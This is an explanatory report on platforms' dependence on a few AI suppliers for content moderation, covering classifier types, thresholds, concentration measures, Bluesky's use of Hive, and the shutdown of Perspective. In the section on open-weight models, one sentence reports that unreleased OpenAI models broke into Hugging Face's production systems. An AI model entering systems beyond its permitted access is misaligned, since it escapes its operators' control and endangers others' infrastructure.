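# Dependence on a few AI suppliers for content moderation: concentration, censorship, pluralism and remedies

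## How automated content classification works and who supplies it

Content moderation is the work of checking what users post on a website or app against its rules, and acting on posts that break them. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, as quoted in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), those actions include removing a post, demoting it, cutting off the money it earns and suspending the account behind it. On early bulletin boards, administrators who belonged to the community moderated by hand. Later platforms (here, any services that host users' content) grew too large for that, and software now makes the first check.

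Much of that software consists of classifiers, which are models that assign content to a category such as "hate speech" or "allowed", usually by giving it a score. The largest social networks build their own. Smaller services often rent, download or adapt one from a supplier, including some of the companies that make the best-known AI models. If many platforms rely on few suppliers, one company's error, change of policy or decision to quit could affect what people may write on otherwise unrelated services. How serious a danger that is for free expression depends partly on how much of the decision about a post the supplier makes and how much it leaves to the platform.

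For years, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, combined its own AI with human reviewers from contractors such as Accenture. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Meta decided to cut back on contractors and rely on more advanced AI, including tools built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. By June, Meta said AI did half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

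### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a photograph with a caption to a mid-sized social network. Before anyone else can see it, software computes a short fingerprint of the image, called a hash, and checks it against a hash list, a shared database of hashes of known forbidden files. A match can block the upload immediately.

This photograph matches nothing, so it goes on to the classifiers, and one returns a score of 0.83 for hate speech on a scale from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely the post is to break the rule, so a post with a high score isn't necessarily vicious. The platform sets a threshold, the score above which it acts, and many platforms set more than one. The makers of the forum software Discourse offered a plugin for Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Forum administrators chose one threshold for warning a user before posting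 and another for flagging the post to moderators. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) described a similar arrangement at Facebook for terrorist content. A higher score moved a post up the queue for specialist reviewers, and Facebook removed posts without review only when the score was very high.

Suppose our network reviews everything that scores above 0.7 and automatically removes everything above 0.95. The photograph then goes into a review queue. The software for this step is separate from the classifier and often comes from a different supplier. ROOST, a non-profit that distributes free safety tools, offers a rules engine called Osprey, which it received from the chat service Discord, and a review console called Coop. A classifier's scores can feed the queues in Coop, and its yes-or-no decisions can trigger automatic enforcement in Osprey.

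A reviewer looks at the photograph, decides that it breaks the rules, and removes it. The user gets a notice and appeals. A person may then review the decision, though language models are now used at this stage too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes models that summarise long threads for reviewers and draft the explanation that the user receives. How much human judgement should remain is unsettled. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has had early access to Meta's new system. In October 2026, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, the Board was still asking for evidence on when to escalate a case to a person and how appeals should work.

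### Four kinds of tool

**Hash lists** can identify only material that someone has already found and judged. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which record features such as shapes and corners and stay similar when a user crops or watermarks the file. The method works at very large scale. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, users tried to upload the killer's video to Facebook about 1.5 million times within a day, and Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts. Within hours it had added about 800 versions of the video to a database shared with other companies. However, a hash carries no information about why somebody posted a file, so matching cannot distinguish a news report from propaganda that uses the same clip. *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), the Global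 Network Initiative's summary of a discussion among its members, reports that hash matching and keyword filters routinely take down lawful material, including documentation of abuses. Hash lists, like shared standards, also raise the governance question of who may add entries and who checks them.

**Classifiers trained on labelled examples** can assess content that nobody has seen before. People label thousands of posts as, say, abusive or acceptable, and a training program finds statistical patterns that distinguish the two groups. The classifier is not given the written policy and has to infer it from the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The first version of Perspective, for example, learned from comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where volunteer editors discuss articles. Paid workers on a micro-task site had labelled those comments for personal attacks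 and harassment. A newspaper that used Perspective on its readers' comments was therefore relying on those workers' judgment of what counts as an attack. To change the rule, a supplier must collect new labels and train the classifier again. These classifiers are fast and cheap, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its newer model, which reads the written policy directly.

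**Guard models** are language models trained to label text or images as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard is the best known. Kath and colleagues say it is more flexible than this definition suggests, because an administrator can put a different policy in the prompt. But in a test reported in Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045 for following a customer's own criteria, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 0.777. Zentropi designed the test and sells a competing model, but test design alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

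**General language models given written rules** are the newest of the four, and practitioners call the method policy-as-prompt. The platform gives the model its policy and a post, and the model returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. A gaming forum can ban talk of cheating and rewrite the ban a week later without training a model. It is harder to tell whether the verdict follows the written rules or reflects the model's own tendencies.

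Large language models are too slow and expensive to run on most posts. Kath and colleagues describe them as specialists for grey areas such as sarcasm and coded insults, used after smaller models have screened the posts. The delivery company DoorDash uses fast in-house models for obvious cases and a language model to score the subtle ones (Pereira, 2026, *SafeChat*). OpenAI uses a similar system internally. The smaller model has more power than it seems to, because a post that it wrongly passes as harmless never reaches the larger one.

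*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents what the industry now calls a decision model. Like a general language model, it takes a platform's written policy as input, but it returns only scores between 0 and 1 for several categories at once, quickly enough for live chat. If decision models prove accurate, they will largely remove the trade-off between flexible rules and affordable ones.

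### Two errors, and what the threshold does to them

Moderation errors are either wrong removals, where a platform acts against content that its rules allow, or missed violations, where it leaves up content that its rules forbid. Engineers measure a classifier's performance on these two errors with precision, the share of its flags that are right, and recall, the share of all violations that it flags.

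If 20,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, a classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000 will produce 16,000 correct flags and 9,800 wrong ones. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 16,000 divided by 25,800, or about 62%. Nearly four in ten flags are wrong, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable posts, because acceptable posts are so much more common.

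This arithmetic also explains why a precision figure from one platform does not carry over to another. The same classifier's precision would rise to 95% on a service where 200,000 posts in a million break the rules, and fall to 7% where only 1,000 do.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier and million posts.

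| Threshold | Violations caught (recall) | Permitted posts flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed violations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 5% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 1,000 | 28% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 16,000 | 9,800 | 4,000 | 62% |
| Higher | 60% | 0.2% | 12,000 | 1,960 | 8,000 | 86% |

The right threshold depends on the service. A service for children might accept the one in the first row, and a forum for political argument the one in the last. What happens to flagged posts matters just as much. If people review every flag, the 9,800 wrong ones mainly waste time and cause delays, but the lower threshold would overwhelm reviewers with 68,000 cases. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, each wrong flag takes down a post that should have stayed up, and the post stays down unless the user wins an appeal.

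Public claims about accuracy seldom include enough information to fill in such a table. In November 2026, Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the company's AI was taking down posts it should not. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both the complaint and the reply could be true. The systems could make fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and still do badly in particular languages, and the employees singled out languages other than English. They could also wrongly remove more posts in total if they act on many more posts than the people did. Accuracy also depends on the kind of content. Members of the Global Network Initiative thought that automation did fairly well on nudity, which is visible in the image,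 and much worse on misinformation, which has to be checked against information outside the post.

### The layers of supply

Between the user and the verdict there may be four different companies. Each can change what happens to a post, though by different means.

The bottom layer is computing, meaning the chips and data centres that run a model, usually supplied as a cloud service. For instance, Microsoft's cloud catalogue lists OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, so Microsoft provides the machines for a model that OpenAI made. A cloud host has little reason to change the decision on a single post. But it can raise prices, and if it suspends a customer or has an outage, every post on that customer's platform either goes through unchecked or has to wait.

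The next layer up is the foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build products, including classifiers. Its developer chooses the training data and decides what the model should treat as harmful. According to Wisniak, the companies that build moderation systems on language models are mainly the foundation model developers themselves, such as OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google. Most other companies take one of these models and train it further or write instructions for it. A new version of the model can therefore change how borderline posts are classified on many platforms, even if those platforms have changed nothing.

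The next layer is the classifier, or the specialist vendor that packages one. The vendor defines the categories, may suggest a threshold, and chooses the underlying model, which customers may not think to ask about. Jigsaw's Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help in moving to another service. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* advertises a replacement that has the same categories and runs on OpenAI's classifier. A site that switches to it has a contract with a small vendor but gets its classifications from one of the largest AI companies. Users on the Discourse forum have discussed replacing Perspective with general language models, such as Google's Gemini Flash, through a plugin that Discourse supplies.

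The platform writes the rules, sets the threshold, chooses between removal and review, and hears appeals. It is normally the only party that can restore a particular post. These powers weaken the case that suppliers decide what people may say. But a platform that keeps the vendor's default settings and employs no reviewers has handed most of that power to the vendor, whatever the contract says. It is hard to find out how many platforms do this because, as Wisniak notes, hardly any information exists on who uses which language model for moderation.

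How a platform obtains its classifier also determines who controls when the classifier changes. A moderation endpoint is a classifier that the platform reaches over the internet while the supplier runs and updates it. If the supplier retrains it, a post that used to score 0.78 may score 0.84, and a platform that acts on posts scoring above 0.8 would now act on that post without having changed its own settings. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI does not serve its open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models through its own interface. Customers run them on infrastructure they control, and the version they downloaded stays the same until they replace it.

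### Moderating posts and filtering chatbots

Many of the same tools also check what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists both filtering a language model's inputs and outputs and labelling online content as uses. Jigsaw built Perspective for comment sections, but according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to measure how offensive their own models' output was.

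Moderating social media posts and moderating chatbot conversations are different tasks, even when the same tool is used for both. Wrongly flagging a post keeps one person's words from an audience, while a wrong flag in a chatbot denies an answer to the person who asked. The material also differs. ToxicChat, a test set of real chatbot queries, contains many jailbreaks, which are elaborate attempts to get a model to break its own rules, and comparatively few plain insults. Kath and colleagues report that classifiers trained on standard social media data, including Jigsaw's, did poorly on ToxicChat, and that training on ToxicChat itself helped a great deal.

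Most published comparisons of guard models concern the chatbot task. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, timed a range of them on 450 prompts from ToxicChat and two other test sets, and discusses problems specific to chatbots, such as holding back an answer until the filter has cleared it. These are often the only kind of results available for a given model, so people cite them in arguments about social media, where they are weak evidence. A guard model that refuses too many chatbot prompts may also remove too many posts, but confirming this requires testing it on posts under the platform's own rules and threshold.

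## Concentration and dependence: what they mean, how far they go and what they have cost

Supply is concentrated when a few suppliers account for most of a market. A platform is dependent on its supplier to the extent that switching would cost money and make moderation worse while the platform adjusts to the replacement. Concentration and dependence often occur together, but either can exist without the other. A vendor that serves 90% of small forums because it is cheap could lose them all within a month if switching takes an afternoon. Conversely, customers can be dependent even in a market divided evenly among ten vendors, if they have spent years fitting their thresholds and review queues to their vendor's scores.

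A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown or withdrawal stops everything that depends on it. A single point of control is a party that can change the outcome for all its dependents with one decision. A cloud host can be a single point of failure while having almost no influence on the decision about a particular post. The operator of a shared hash list can be a single point of control without being a single point of failure. If platforms keep their own copies of the list, matching continues when the operator goes offline, but one new entry can block a file on every platform at the next update. The supplier of a moderation endpoint is both, because it can switch the classifier off or retrain it.

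Because many classifiers are cheap and some are free, losing a classifier or having it change is usually a bigger risk to a platform than a price rise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) applies the standard economic result that a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If classifiers make up 2% of a platform's costs, a 10% rise in their price adds 0.2% to those costs. Losing an input altogether, however, can stop production even if the input cost very little.

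### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, take each supplier's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it. United States agencies now treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They used that threshold from 1982 to 2010, raised it to 2,500, and restored it in 2023, according to *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on concentration in blockchain systems.

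How concentrated the market is depends on which layer of supply one counts. Suppose five vendors each provide 20% of the moderation classifiers that platforms buy. The index is 5 × 20², or 2,000, which is slightly above the threshold. If three of the vendors build on foundation model A and two on model B, the shares at the model layer are 60% and 40%, and the index is 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200, the equivalent of fewer than two equal suppliers. If two of the vendors using model A merged, the vendor index would rise to 2,800 while the model index stayed at 5,200. A regulator looking only at vendors would worry about the merger and miss the higher concentration at the model layer.

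Measured concentration depends on the unit as much as on the layer. In a hypothetical market of 100 platforms, the five largest build their own classifiers and each carry 18% of all posts. The other 95 all buy from one vendor and together carry the remaining 10%. The index is 1,720 when measured by posts, which is below the threshold, but about 9,030 when measured by platforms. The figure based on posts is the better guide to how much speech passes through one company's classifier, while the figure based on platforms better describes the position of someone who wants to start a new forum.

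Even a well-chosen index doesn't show whether suppliers are abusing their position. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can become more concentrated because efficient firms are winning customers.

### What the market figures cover

Published scores for AI models in general differ. Akimitsu calculated about 1,150 for July 2026, using traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. This traffic probably understates how concentrated the wider market is, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for language-model services, put the score at 2,086 in early 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The study calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", which fits the 2010 thresholds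 but not the current one.

The table sets these scores beside Akimitsu's figures for other parts of the AI industry.

| What is counted | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models, by developer | about 490 | 2025 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter, by provider | about 1,150 | July 2026 |
| Cloud infrastructure, by company | 1,410 | 2025 |
| Language-model services, by provider | 2,086 | early 2026 |
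| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, by company | 4,174 | 2025 |
| New frontier models, by developer's country | about 5,539 | 2026, part-year |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company | 8,100 | 2025 |

None of these rows covers moderation classifiers, and a general score is a poor substitute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, broke down OpenRouter's 2025 traffic by type of use and found that a few commercial providers dominated some uses, including translation and programming, while other uses were more open. Moderation could belong to either group.

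Maps of business relationships don't fill the gap. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Among companies with ties involving AI models, the best-connected tenth held about 85% of those ties. Concentration across the whole network was rising even as more organisations joined it. But the paper counted relationships, not revenue or volume of use, and about 80% of them appeared in only one document. Private contracts, such as those for hate-speech classifiers, may not appear in public documents at all.

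The market shares needed to calculate a concentration index for moderation are therefore missing, and Wisniak found little disclosure from which to estimate them. Some individual arrangements become public, usually because a vendor advertises a well-known client or a platform chooses to name its supplier.

### Bluesky and Hive

The social network Bluesky, which had 41 million users at the end of 2025, is unusually open about its moderation. It publishes a log of the labels, such as "adult" or "rude", that it puts on posts and accounts. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides a post, shows a warning or displays it normally. Bluesky (2026) discloses in its transparency report for 2025 that it sends every uploaded image and video to Hive, a commercial vendor. It then converts Hive's verdicts into its own labels and applies them automatically.

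Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, list nine main labels for harmful posts and count six as automated through Hive: pornography, sexually suggestive content, sexual artwork, nudity, graphic media and self-harm. Human moderators assign the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats. It is doubtful that the sexual artwork label is automated. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, found that it typically appeared 10.8 days after a post, while the other five appeared within seconds. Moderators mostly applied it after users appealed against an automated label on their art.

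Hive's six categories account for about 90% of the 16.49 million labels that Bluesky applied in 2025, or roughly 41,000 labels a day. Moderators, who applied about 1,000 labels a day for rudeness, intolerance and threats, could not take over that work by hand, so Hive is a single point of failure for these labels unless Bluesky has a substitute ready. If Hive failed, the main harm would be unwanted sexual images in people's feeds. Bluesky allows consensual adult content, and in 2025 it applied 14.2 million labels to such material but made fewer than 2,000 removals.

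Hive has less control over Bluesky's labels than these volumes suggest. It returns scores for 128 visual classes, and Bluesky's rules decide which of them count and at what threshold. Under the rules Bluesky published in 2024, for instance, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label. Singh and colleagues searched for harmful posts that the system had missed and found 36. For 22 of them, Hive's score for a relevant class was fairly high but below Bluesky's threshold. For the other 14, Hive had given high scores to classes that Bluesky's rules ignore. Bluesky could therefore have caught many of these posts without changing supplier, but it would also have applied more wrong labels. Because Bluesky's thresholds are fixed, any retraining of Hive's classifier could still change which posts are labelled.

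Although this arrangement is open, outsiders cannot fully check it, because Hive offers ordinary developers a different version of its interface from the one large business customers can use. The researchers had to use the developers' version, and their reconstruction flagged 311 of 336 posts that Bluesky had labelled automatically.

Hive's classifications also affect services that have no contract with it. Blacksky, a community on the same network as Bluesky, runs its own moderation service but uses Bluesky's labels to filter sexually explicit images out of its main feeds. According to Bluesky's technical documentation, Bluesky's own app always applies the company's in-house moderation, but other apps on the network can decide whose labels to use. Blacksky could therefore choose other labels, but relying on Bluesky, and through Bluesky on Hive, saves it a great deal of work.

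### Why leaving may be easier than it looks

Because the largest social networks build their own classifiers, an outage at a specialist vendor would leave much of social media unaffected. Meta was testing language models trained on its own Community Standards by February 2024, according to Wisniak. These in-house systems mean that one vendor couldn't silence the whole internet, but they don't help small forums, which can't use them.

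Open-weight models are more useful to smaller services. According to Akimitsu's figures, Chinese open-weight models alone handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, so there are plenty of models to download. On Bluesky posts, the best open-weight model that Majumdar and colleagues tested came fairly close to the best closed one.

Running such a model at the scale of a mid-sized network also looks feasible. In the same study, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 checked the text and images of about 49 posts a minute against Bluesky's full policy. Bluesky receives about half a million posts with images or video a day, or roughly 350 a minute. Seven or eight copies of the model on similar machines could keep up with the average flow. Videos and busy hours would require more, and someone would have to maintain the system. A company with engineers could set this up within months, but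 a volunteer who runs a hobby forum probably couldn't. Dependence is therefore likely to be greatest among services too small to appear in market statistics.

Downloading a model also protects a platform against problems at the company that distributes it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Cen and colleagues traced the incident through 35 documents, which are not evidence of an outage. Even if the site had gone down, a platform with its own copy of a classifier could have kept using it.

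### The Perspective API

The drawbacks of dependence are best documented for Perspective, a moderation tool that Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers. Jigsaw is closing Perspective on December 31, 2026, and stopped considering requests for access or larger quotas after February. It said that demand for a standalone tool had fallen as AI improved and that its own mission had changed.

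*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers had come to rely on Perspective, and found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 18 were critiques, 83 compared it with other systems, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. In the last three groups, 140 papers in all, the findings or the models depended on Perspective's scores being sound.

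Those scores changed without clear notice. Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language change. But it kept no public list of changes and gave users no way to stay on an older version. It announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce every update even there.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text with a newer version of Perspective. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce offensive continuations. Although the prompts were unchanged, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. This shows how large the effect of an unannounced update can be, but not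 that a newspaper using Perspective would have flagged half as many comments, because readers' comments are a different kind of text.

The same researchers rescored HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models partly by the toxicity of their output. HELM had stored each model's scores when it added the model, so it was comparing results from different versions of Perspective. Newer versions usually gave lower scores, which put models tested earlier at a disadvantage. Scoring all 37 with one version changed the ranking, although the least toxic models moved little. Jigsaw's updates had unintentionally affected how competing companies' products compared. In this sense, one company controlled a shared measure years before its decision to close Perspective made the service a single point of failure.

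Users had practical reasons to stay with Perspective. It responded within about a tenth of a second, accepted plain text and covered 18 languages. Jigsaw published more about how the tool worked than most commercial suppliers do, and its links with Google and Wikimedia made it credible. Perspective also did better than academic hate-speech classifiers in realistic tests, though none of them did well. Researchers also needed it to make their results comparable with earlier studies and benchmarks that had used it. Each new paper that used Perspective made it harder to leave, even for people who knew about its faults.

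A website that used Perspective to moderate comments has to find and configure a replacement, though it doesn't need to match earlier academic studies. A Perspective score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning across sites, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a test set in which half the texts were toxic, a far higher proportion than on most sites. Another classifier's 0.8 may reflect a stricter or looser standard, so moderators have to test the new tool on their own posts and choose new thresholds. On the Discourse forum, an administrator who found an older Gemini model inadequate had written, "basically I do not have a toxicity tool except this API". Another administrator learned of Perspective's closure only while switching the plugin off.

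Neither Jigsaw nor Hartmann and colleagues estimate what the closure costs platforms. A well-staffed publisher should be able to manage, with most of a year's notice and many other models available. Researchers lose more, because nobody can recheck an old Perspective score after the closure. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a partial record, along with ten requirements for any successor. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models, and point out that closure was not the only option. Meta, for example, transferred its testing platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

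Some users may be moving from one dependence to another. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is also free, and it sorts content into 13 fixed categories. Customers can reach it through a name that always points to the latest model. Hartmann and colleagues say this repeats the conditions that made Perspective risky. Their criticism is fair about versions and ownership, although a site could limit the damage by running its own tests after each change.

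### Terms of use

A supplier can also end or restrict access for one customer while serving everyone else. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the binding rules that 30 developers set for users of their models. As of April 2024, the policies together contained 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy listed 69, and the start-up Writer's listed 14. Some developers used their terms to keep out competitors or whole industries. The usual penalties were account bans and limits on the number of requests. These terms may have changed since.

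Most of the restrictions would not stop a platform from moderating. Bans on hateful or violent material generally apply to generating it, and Klyman notes that models will classify the same material on request. Restrictions on who the customer is or what it does pose a greater threat. A social network whose owner also develops AI might count as a competitor, and an adult site might belong to an excluded industry. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so it is hard to know whether any platform has lost access to its classifier because of these restrictions.

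Twelve of the 30 developers released the weights of their main models openly but restricted their use. Meta did so through its Llama 2 licence, which more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face had adopted. A platform that breaks such a licence risks a legal dispute, but the developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on the platform's own machines.

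## How a model maker's judgements carry over into platforms' decisions

A platform can write its own rules and set its own thresholds, and still get its verdicts from a model that another company trained. Wisniak, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), argues that the model's maker then influences what people may say on services it doesn't own. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

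1. A foundation model embodies judgements about contested speech, such as what counts as hatred or as support for terrorism. Its maker builds them in during training, whether or not it means to.
2. Many platforms build their moderation on a few such models.
3. Most of these platforms do not override the judgements, or cannot, because doing so takes money and expertise.
4. The maker's view therefore becomes the working rule on many services, including some whose written policies differ from it.

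In a hypothetical example from Wisniak, a developer's model wrongly classifies pro-Palestinian users as terrorists, and any platform that uses the model silences them unless it has retrained the model on that point. Content that the model wrongly treats as harmless can likewise stay up on every service that uses the model.

Wisniak concedes that few organisations are likely to hand all their moderation to one provider's language model soon, and that most platforms fine-tune the models they use (train them further on their own examples). Smaller platforms that install a ready-made guard model such as Llama Guard are, in Wisniak's view, the most exposed. Wisniak told Hendrix (2025), in the interview *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, that the method was to imagine possible harms and then ask engineers and other experts whether they were realistic. The argument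 is therefore an informed hypothesis, and most of the evidence for or against it must come from other people's tests.

The second premise is hard to test without market shares for moderation. Wisniak told Hendrix that services such as Discord and Reddit typically license or adapt other companies' models, which is plausible because training a model is expensive. But researchers can test whether models reflect different judgements and whether platforms can override those judgements.

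### Different models, different defaults

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compares the scores that seven systems gave the same sentences. The systems were two moderation endpoints, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral; four general language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3; and Perspective. The researchers generated more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. A typical hateful sentence said that "all" or "some" members of a group had a vile quality, and many also called for action against them. The researchers put 125 groups into the same templates to see how far a sentence's score depended on which group it targeted.

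Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. For sentences about "woke people", they ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's endpoint to 0.943 for Mistral's. The systems agreed more closely about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or interest groups.

These averages exaggerate how differently platforms would act, because each system has its own scale. Judging by the pattern of results, OpenAI's endpoint flags text that scores above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags text above about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scores 0.5 on both. A platform can also set its own threshold.

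Sentences that fell at opposite ends of the two scales are better evidence of different judgements. Mistral's endpoint scored positive statements about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02 and 0.03. Both results are defensible, since praise for the Klan can promote it but the sentences themselves attack nobody. The systems also differed on sentences that called people "great" but referred to them by an anti-Black slur. Claude scored these between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's endpoint scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. A platform that uses one of these systems with its default settings also adopts its judgement of whether a slur in a friendly sentence is hateful.

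Two products from one company can differ, so these answers do not simply represent the company's view. OpenAI's endpoint scored hostile sentences about Christians at 0.814 on average, almost twice its score for "woke people". GPT-4o's scores for the two groups were much closer, at 0.588 and 0.464. The endpoint's published definitions may partly explain this. OpenAI reserves its "hate" category for attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and classes hatred of other groups, for example chess players, as harassment.

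The study supports the claim that models come with judgements about contested speech, at least for English sentences built from templates and for models that their makers have since replaced. It cannot show whether platforms must accept those judgements. Fasching and Lelkes wanted to see the models' defaults, so they gave them no definition of hate speech, whereas a platform with a written policy would supply one.

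### What a threshold can change

A platform that uses a moderation endpoint has limited controls. OpenAI's endpoint returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category, and OpenAI advises customers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than to block content automatically. The customer can ignore a category, set a strict threshold for threats and a lenient one for violence, or send everything to human reviewers. It cannot edit a definition or add a category, so a gaming forum that bans talk of cheating would need another tool for that rule.

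A platform can use a threshold to choose how many posts to act on, but not to change the order in which the classifier ranks them, which the supplier's training determines. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.85 to a friendly remark containing a slur once aimed at the speakers' own group, and 0.55 to a veiled insult from an outsider. Any threshold low enough to catch the insult also catches the friendly remark.

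A classifier with many narrow outputs, such as Hive's, leaves more decisions to the platform. Bluesky, for example, can treat underwear differently from nudity, even though Hive trained the classifier that recognises both. But the platform's settings can stop working as intended when the supplier retrains the classifier, and OpenAI warns that policies relying on scores from its endpoint "may need recalibration over time".

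### What a written policy can change

General language models give a platform more control because it can state its rules to them in words. Majumdar and colleagues tested how much difference the words make. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal sets: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of the disagreements. Only 2.7% of the random posts needed a label, compared with 34.6% of the unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones.

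The researchers gave each model the policy in stages. The shortest version, at 242 words, only described the labels. Longer versions added Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for the rules, or detailed notes on what each label covers and what it exempts. The full text came to 3,014 words and 177 rules.

To compare the models, the study used F1, a single figure that combines precision, the share of correct flags, with recall, the share of violations caught:

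F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, which gives an F1 score of 0.60 (2 × 0.55 × 0.67 ÷ 1.22). A perfect system would score 1. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Bluesky's existing system flagged none of the random posts wrongly but caught only 12% of those that needed a label, so its F1 was 0.22, even though its precision and recall average 0.56.

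F1 also rises when violations are common. The leading general models all scored 0.92 on the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which did need a label. The results below are for the random posts, which are closest to what a platform handles every day.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
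| Qwen 3.5 (open-weight) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout (open-weight) | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mistral's general model (open-weight) | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4, given Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's existing system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, using its own list of harms | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral, given Bluesky's policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

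Small differences in this table mean little, because fewer than 30 of the random posts needed a label. Gemini and Gemma caught the same share of those posts. Gemini did better overall only because it wrongly flagged fewer posts, though almost half of its flags were still wrong.

When the policy contained only label descriptions, models flagged far more of the random posts than the human judges did. Adding detailed rules that spelled out exceptions, for example that crude language about a situation is not an attack on a person, roughly halved the flagging and moved the verdicts closer to human judgement, raising F1 by up to 25%. A platform that gives a model only a list of forbidden categories therefore leaves the exceptions to the model's defaults.

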